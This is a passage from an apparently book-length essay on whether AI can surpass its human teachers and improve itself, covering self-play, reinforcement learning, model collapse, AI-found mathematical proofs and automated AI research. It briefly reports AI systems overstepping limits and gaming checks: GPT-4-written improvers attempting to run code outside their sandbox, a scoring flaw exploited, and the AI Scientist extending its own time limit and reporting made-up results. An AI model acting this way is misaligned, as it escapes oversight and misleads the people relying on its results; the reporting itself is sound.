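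Models also make different mistakes than people do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. A person who knew the rule would do about equally well on both. OpenAI's later model o1 scored much higher but showed the same tendency.

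Language models also learn differently from people. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion fragments of text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in October 2025 that AI companies are building "ghosts" and not animals. Evolution equips a zebra to run soon after birth. Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy" evolution because it also gives a model abilities to start from, but it does so by training the model to imitate documents. He expected the result to be a different kind of intelligence, though further training might make it more like an animal's.

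Training on text therefore seems to recover much of the structure in what people think, but there is little sign that it recovers the mechanism that produces those thoughts. A system with a different mechanism need not share all of our limits.

### Passing the teachers

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so human intelligence doesn't limit how difficult the task can be. Suppose a web page lists scrambled codes, each followed by the original word. Whoever made the page could scramble the words in a moment with a program, but a perfect predictor would have to unscramble the codes, which may be practically impossible. Scientists also copy their results from their instruments, while a predictor has to work them out from the description of the experiment.

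This argument is right about the task, but it doesn't show how far training will get. A model can keep reducing its error by learning more names and turns of phrase. Even a perfect predictor of mediocre chess players will play mediocre chess if people ask it for a likely move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution to this problem in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, using only games between players rated below a chosen limit. The models didn't look ahead, and nothing in their training rewarded winning. The models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500, but the one trained with a limit of 1,500 did not clearly surpass the players it learned from.

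The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible move i a score sᵢ, and the program picks that move with probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the program reproduces the mixture of moves it learned from, blunders included. Close to zero, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six bad ones. At τ = 1 the program plays the best move 40 percent of the time, and with τ near zero it always does. Lowering τ in effect takes a vote among the players the program learned from, which works when they make different mistakes. If 60 percent of them make the same mistake, the program will make it every time when τ is near zero. Zhang and colleagues think the games of the 1,500-rated group were not varied enough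 for the vote to help.

Language models can also combine the knowledge of chemists, lawyers and programmers, which no single person has. Imitation can therefore produce a system more reliable and better informed than any of the people it imitates. It is harder to see how a vote among people could produce an idea that none of them had.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo's designers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, which it did correctly 57 percent of the time. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Learning from human games did not limit AlphaGo to the moves people usually play. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it made a famous move that it estimated a person would choose about one time in 10,000.

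Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, left the human games out altogether. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and improved as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses these guesses to explore about 1,600 continuations. This usually leads it to a better move than the network's first guess.
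3. It plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training moves the network's first guesses closer to the choices that the search made, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The improved network then makes the next search better. This is bootstrapping, and the rules of Go supply the only outside judgment.

| | AlphaGo, as it played Lee | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
|---|---|---|
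| Human games | Millions of positions | None |
| Training | Several months | 72 hours, 4.9 million games against itself |
| Specialised AI chips used in play | 48 | 4 |
| Result | Beat Lee 4–1 | Beat this version of AlphaGo 100–0 |

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the table alone does not show that the human games were a handicap. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design only on human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in strength within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but had started from human games. Human examples were evidently unnecessary in Go, and they may have biased Master towards weaker play.

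This kind of practice can leave weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a free Go program with a similar design. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although it played badly against people. Human players then learned its strategy and used it themselves.

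### Practice with a checker

A program can check the answer to a sum, but no fixed rule can judge an essay. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used automatic checking in *STaR*, which bootstraps a language model's reasoning. They asked a model to write out its reasoning for each question, kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, and trained the original model on those. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

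The model, GPT-J, scored 72.5 percent on a test of common sense, compared with 60 percent after ordinary training on the answers alone. That was nearly the score of a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On school mathematics problems, its score rose from 5.8 to 10.7 percent. The check was rather weak, because a model can guess the right option out of five and support it with nonsense.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero model skipped the usual stage of learning from human demonstrations of reasoning. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules scored each one. In the basic form of the method, the training weight for answer i is

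Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r,

where r is the score. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct ones get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for strong school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the most common of 64 answers was used. The model learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, since its training mainly rewarded correct answers.

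DeepSeek still needed people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own. The model wrote short programs, posed puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output, and then tried to solve the puzzles. A computer ran the programs to check its answers. The reward for inventing a puzzle was 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model always or never succeeded, which favoured puzzles that were hard but possible. The average score of a model with seven billion weights rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

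The quality of the checker matters most on the hardest problems, where progress would take a model beyond what it knows. Suppose that a model makes 10,000 attempts at problems it solves 1 percent of the time, producing 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones will pass 495 wrong answers, so more than four fifths of the new training data will be wrong. On problems that the model solves half the time, only about one in 21 of the answers accepted by the same checker would be wrong.

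### Training on unchecked text

Models trained on their own unchecked output can get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

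The cause is partly statistical. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve from them, draws 100 new numbers from the estimate, and repeats the process. Samples often miss rare values, so later generations lose them. With one standard way of estimating the spread, the average variance shrinks by 1 percent each round, so about 37 percent (0.99^100) remains after 100 rounds.

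This does not mean that the spread of AI text must ruin future models. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10 percent of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. If E is the error after the first round in a simple statistical model, replacing the data raises it to nE after n rounds. Keeping all the old data limits it to

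E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = E × π²/6, or about 1.64E.

They found the same contrast in experiments with language and image models. Keeping real data prevents collapse, but doesn't by itself make each generation better than the last. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that selecting the better outputs could produce that improvement, even with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker picked out good answers well enough.

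### Whether practice adds anything new

Reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts, often hundreds. Training had apparently made the models use some familiar routes to an answer more often and stop using some others.

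Some of the untrained models' successes may have been luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was correct too, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead on some tests. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and the model learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt.

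Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, which could not have been in its earlier training data. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations improved its performance on longer combinations, but training on its own correct answers to the same problems did not. The claim that practice never adds a new skill therefore looks false, though Yue and colleagues may well have been right about the models they tested.

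Greater consistency also matters more than the word "sharpening" suggests, because it can amount to a new ability in practice. Suppose a proof needs ten steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will finish one attempt in ten billion. At 90 percent per step, it will finish about one in three.

### Leaving the design to search

People still choose the training method and most of the problems in these systems. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating much more of this work in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described the usual approach as finding the ingredients of intelligence one by one and later trying to put them together. His alternative, "AI-generating algorithms", would search for the structure of the network, search for the way it learns, and generate the environments it learns in.

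Evolution needed a planet and billions of years for a search of this kind. Clune hoped that good starting points and better search would greatly reduce the computation needed, and he thought his approach might turn out to be the fastest. He and his colleagues had tried a small version in POET, a program that invents obstacle courses while simulated walkers learn to cross them. It kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved walkers between courses. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers trained there from scratch could not learn to cross. The easier courses had served as stepping stones in a sequence that nobody had planned.

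POET produced good walkers but nothing close to general intelligence. Its designers also chose the kinds of obstacle, much as Samuel chose the features for his checkers program. Clune's proposal still shows how people could start the search for a superintelligence without designing one. They would need an environment rich enough to favor intelligence, and enough computing power to run the search until it emerged.

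David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expected human data to run short in important fields, and wanted agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and the results. Rewards would come from measurements, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of an untried plan. They pointed out that a machine trained to imitate how people reasoned several thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits. It would need to test its ideas against the world to discover they were wrong.

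Measured results are a better guide than an expert's guess when the measurement captures what people want. But an agent rewarded for exam results may teach only what is on the exam, and some results take years to appear. Silver and Sutton suggested that people could adjust the mixture of rewards over time, which would keep human judgment involved.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies fixed rules of logic without statistical guessing, so the process is more than one AI checking another's work.

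A Lean check proves only the formal statement that someone entered. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Readers therefore have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

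On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution involved a group of about 10,000 agents and came 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. The company's researchers chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups, and passed the most useful findings between them.

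The agents also had a human method to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining difficulty was to make that force smooth. The Lean proof appears sound, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the accompanying paper doesn't contain the same proof.

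In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so these figures don't give a success rate. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and corrected 14 others.

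Much of this collection still needs checking. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the model's work on two of them for experts to examine: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The third was that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. This is half of another million-dollar problem, and the proof does not address the other half, the "mass gap". The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Mint's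 *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the Lean version on 10 November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is

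ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That result follows from the full hypothesis, so it is now established even if the manuscript contains a mistake.

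Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
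4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth test matters because researchers had found several bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Anthropic staff and Claude then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and this version passed six checkers. An error now seems very unlikely.

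The proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the guide leaves thirteen steps unproved and refers readers to the Lean code for some of the material it relies on. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete readable account by December, and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

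Alpöge writes, in an account thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he noticed two ideas working together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), that OpenAI's weaker result had used many familiar ideas, but that this proof looked completely different at first glance. If that impression holds up, Claude did more than combine what the people it learned from had already tried.

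These results also partly resolve a difficulty with Turing's plan, which relied on the experimenter to judge the child machine. Mathematicians could certify a proof that none of them fully understood, because the checker didn't need to be as clever as whoever found it. Yudkowsky responded by arguing that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky's view is plausible for the parts of AI research that have quick and exact tests, such as making code run faster, but much less certain for work that has no such test, such as choosing which large experiment to run.

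## 2016 to 2025: The first tests of AI improving AI

By the time of the Riemann proof, researchers had spent ten years trying AI on the parts of AI research that have quick and exact tests. One of these is choosing a neural network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer does and how they connect. Experts had mostly done this by trial and error. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), automating it became a mainstream topic after two researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, published their results.

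### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others that recognise objects in small photographs. It works as follows:

1. The controller describes a new network layer by layer. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their number from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also picks which earlier layers feed into this one.
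2. A computer builds the network, trains it on 45,000 photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it writes more descriptions like the accurate ones.

Each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options, so a network of 15 layers has about 10^27 possible versions, not counting the connections. The controller tried 12,800 of them. This took three to four weeks on 800 graphics chips, or roughly 50 years of work for a single chip.

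The best 15-layer network misclassified 5.5 percent of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then placed two layers that shrink the image at positions they chose, and the controller found a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47 percent. They added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent. The best similar human design had reached 3.74 percent, and another human design, using a technique the controller couldn't select, had reached 3.46 percent. The search therefore roughly matched human experts, with a fair amount of help from Zoph and Le.

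It did better on language. Zoph and Le had the controller design the repeating unit of a network that predicts the next word, from about 6 × 10^16 possibilities. The resulting network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words, compared with 66 for the best earlier network. The first few steps of the new unit looked a lot like those of the LSTM, a unit that people had designed in 1997.

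Search methods that needed less compute soon followed, but human researchers designed the most important architecture, the transformer, a year later. The search also didn't improve its own controller, because the networks it produced could sort photographs but couldn't design other networks.

### AlphaEvolve

Zoph and Le's controller could only combine items from a menu. A language model can propose almost any change to a program, so people no longer have to write the menu. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an announcement from May of that year, describes a system built on this idea:

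1. A person states the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which can be quite naive. The person also usually supplies the evaluator, a program that runs any candidate and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs found so far and shows them to Google's Gemini models.
3. The models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
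4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into a database, and the next round draws on the best entries.

This is Ashby's scheme, except that the variations come from a model trained on a great deal of code instead of from a noisy vacuum tube. The company applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. One new method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

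AlphaEvolve also improved the computing systems behind its own models. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. It also sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23 percent. A kernel is a small routine that the chips run repeatedly, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers. Alexander Novikov, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the speedup saved 1 percent of the whole training run.

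The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If its running time fell by 23 percent and the whole run got 1 percent shorter, the kernel's share must have been

0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3 percent.

If "23 percent" instead means that the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7 percent and its share of training time was 5.3 percent. Either way, the kernel took about 5 percent of training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that much.

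Gemini had therefore helped make its own training more efficient, which is bootstrapping. But the gain was small. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so ordinary research cuts the compute needed for a given result by 1 percent in just over three days. A faster kernel is a different kind of saving, but it also gets more training out of the same chips. The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

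People still had plenty to do when using AlphaEvolve. The company set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they spent many months refining how they stated their problems. They kept discovering constraints they had not known to mention, and had to adjust the scoring until it led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likewise notes that users typically supply the evaluator.

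Google has since offered AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. According to a daily.dev summary of a later company update, it doubled the speed at which the payments firm Klarna trains a transformer. If that figure is right, Klarna's code probably had much more room for improvement than Google's.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolding

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. Other researchers gave a system its own code to improve, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber had in mind. That code was the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that determines which prompts to send the model, how often to send them and what to do with the outputs.

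Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called the improver. It takes a task, a first solution and a way to score solutions, asks a language model for several better solutions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, they could tell it to improve itself. In symbols,

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

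where L is the language model, Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces on a set of test tasks.

In the main test, a program had to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label marks whether a hidden selection of the string's bits adds up to an odd number, but some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, the improver's average score rose over the first three rounds. One improved version also did better on five new tasks. Its score rose from 21 to 75 percent on a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

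With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell instead. Only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3 percent, because the model often had reasonable ideas but wrote faulty code for them. This looks a little like von Neumann's threshold, but the test covered only one puzzle and a few rounds, so it gives little evidence of how far the improvement could go.

The scoring also went wrong, much as it had in EURISKO. One improver returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and a flaw in the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and about 42 of them tried to run code outside the restricted environment that Zelikman and colleagues had set up. The comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason.

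Zelikman and colleagues did not claim full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights never changed. They also did not think the scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the idea further with an agent that writes software. Jeff Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of the senior researchers. It tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help:

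1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and goes on to more if it does well.
4. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

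The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent could view part of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench tasks involve fixing real problems in open-source software, and Polyglot tasks are exercises in several programming languages.

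| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, full test | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, with the agent that the search found on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The new features also helped with models and tasks not used in the search, so their benefits were not limited to one test. The starting agent did no better with the newer Claude than with the older one, which suggests that a crude scaffold can hide much of a model's ability.

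Scores on small samples need some caution. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full test. An agent that solves 30 percent of all tasks will often score 6 or 7 points higher or lower on 50 of them by chance, so the top score among many agents is partly due to luck.

A control experiment is more relevant to whether the gains compound. Zhang and colleagues reran the search with the original agent doing all the rewriting, so that improved agents never wrote their own successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full version kept improving. Better coding agents therefore seem to be better at rewriting coding agents, at least over 80 rounds. The search also selected agents automatically, using the benchmark, whereas Lenat had done some of the selecting for EURISKO by hand.

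But the agent could rewrite only the scaffold, not the language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues hope later versions will also rewrite the code that trains the model. They left this out because of the computing power it would need. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. The resulting agent matched the best open-source agents they compared it with, but not the best commercial ones.

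Successors have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### The price of a check

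These four systems work in much the same way, and their success depends on being able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones with little computation.

| System | What it changed | What people fixed | How it checked one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Layout of a small network | The menu of parts, the goal, the controller's design | Trained the network, which could take hours |
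| AlphaEvolve | Any program it was given | The problem and usually the evaluator | Ran the program |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its own scaffold | The model and the scoring rule | Tried it on a set of small puzzles |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The model, the benchmark, the rules of the search | Had it attempt 10 to 200 coding tasks |

Most of the changes these systems tried were useless, but that hardly matters when testing a change takes little time and compute. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had needed a three-month training run to judge each new agent, its 80 rounds would have taken 20 years, run one after another. Trials on small models avoid some of this delay, but somebody then has to judge which results will hold for full-size models.

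People also chose every problem in the table. This was fairly easy because everyone agrees that a faster kernel is better, but in other areas choosing problems is much of a research scientist's job.

### Longer tasks and whole papers

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, released a test called RE-Bench. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues wrote its seven research engineering tasks, such as making a kernel run faster or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. AI agents built on the best models of the time got the same tasks and computers.

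Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people. They got most of their results by making many fairly short attempts and keeping the best, whereas the experts learned more about the problem and kept improving their solutions.

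RE-Bench was good evidence that AI could already do some research engineering quickly, but could not yet sustain a long piece of work. The results apply to models from 2024, and every task came with a score that the agent could check as it worked. An agent that is good at these tasks may still be poor at research without such a score.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI attempted that kind of research with the AI Scientist, which it built with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia and introduced in *The AI Scientist* (2024). According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code to test it, runs the experiments, plots the results, writes a complete paper and then reviews it. The first version started from human-written code templates, but a second version, which Yamada and colleagues described in 2025, did not use them.

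Sakana and its partners sent three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper, which reported that a training method had not worked, got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it as planned.

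The result is real but modest, because people had picked the three papers from a larger batch and the other two did not meet the standard. Sakana's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than workshops do.

An outside test of the first version was much less favourable. The computer scientist Joeran Beel and two colleagues reported in 2025 that 42 percent of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors. The system presented well-known techniques as new ideas, cited very few papers, and sometimes reported made-up results. The researchers still found it remarkable that a complete paper cost only $6 to $15 and took only a few hours of human work.

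One would expect those faults where checks are weak. A computer can detect a program crash immediately, but the system had no reliable way to tell whether an idea was new. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the AI Scientist also sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

All of these tests measured what AI could do by itself. In 2025 AI contributed to AI research mainly by helping people write code, so its effect on their speed mattered more than what it could do alone. Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one of them, developers with an AI assistant finished 56 percent faster, but they were all writing the same very basic web server, a task that would have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

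*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, run for METR. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each job, with equal odds. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

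The jobs took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. For a job that takes an hour without AI, the developers had expected to need about 46 minutes with it. They took about 71, and afterwards believed they had taken 48. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast about 37 minutes.

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the jobs that allowed it. If they had been able to tell when it would help, they would have used it only then, and should not have been slower on average. They were quite good at predicting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

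Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well, including many conventions that nobody had written down.

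In preliminary tests, an agent working alone often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. It did well on what a computer can easily check, but worse on the standards human reviewers apply.

As Becker and colleagues acknowledged, the trial did not show that AI slows programmers down in general. They thought that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code could well be much faster with AI. METR (2025) later said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". Many AI researchers felt faster with AI. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, a successful machine-learning researcher said that models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But he was talking about well-chosen tasks, whereas METR's trial selected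 at random which tasks developers could use AI for.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results point the other way, but with wide margins of error:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
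| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include no effect. The bigger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the people and jobs for which AI helped most. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. METR concluded that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, and by more than its figures showed, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much.

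METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, because people may use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week without the project benefiting much. The median answers to the questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

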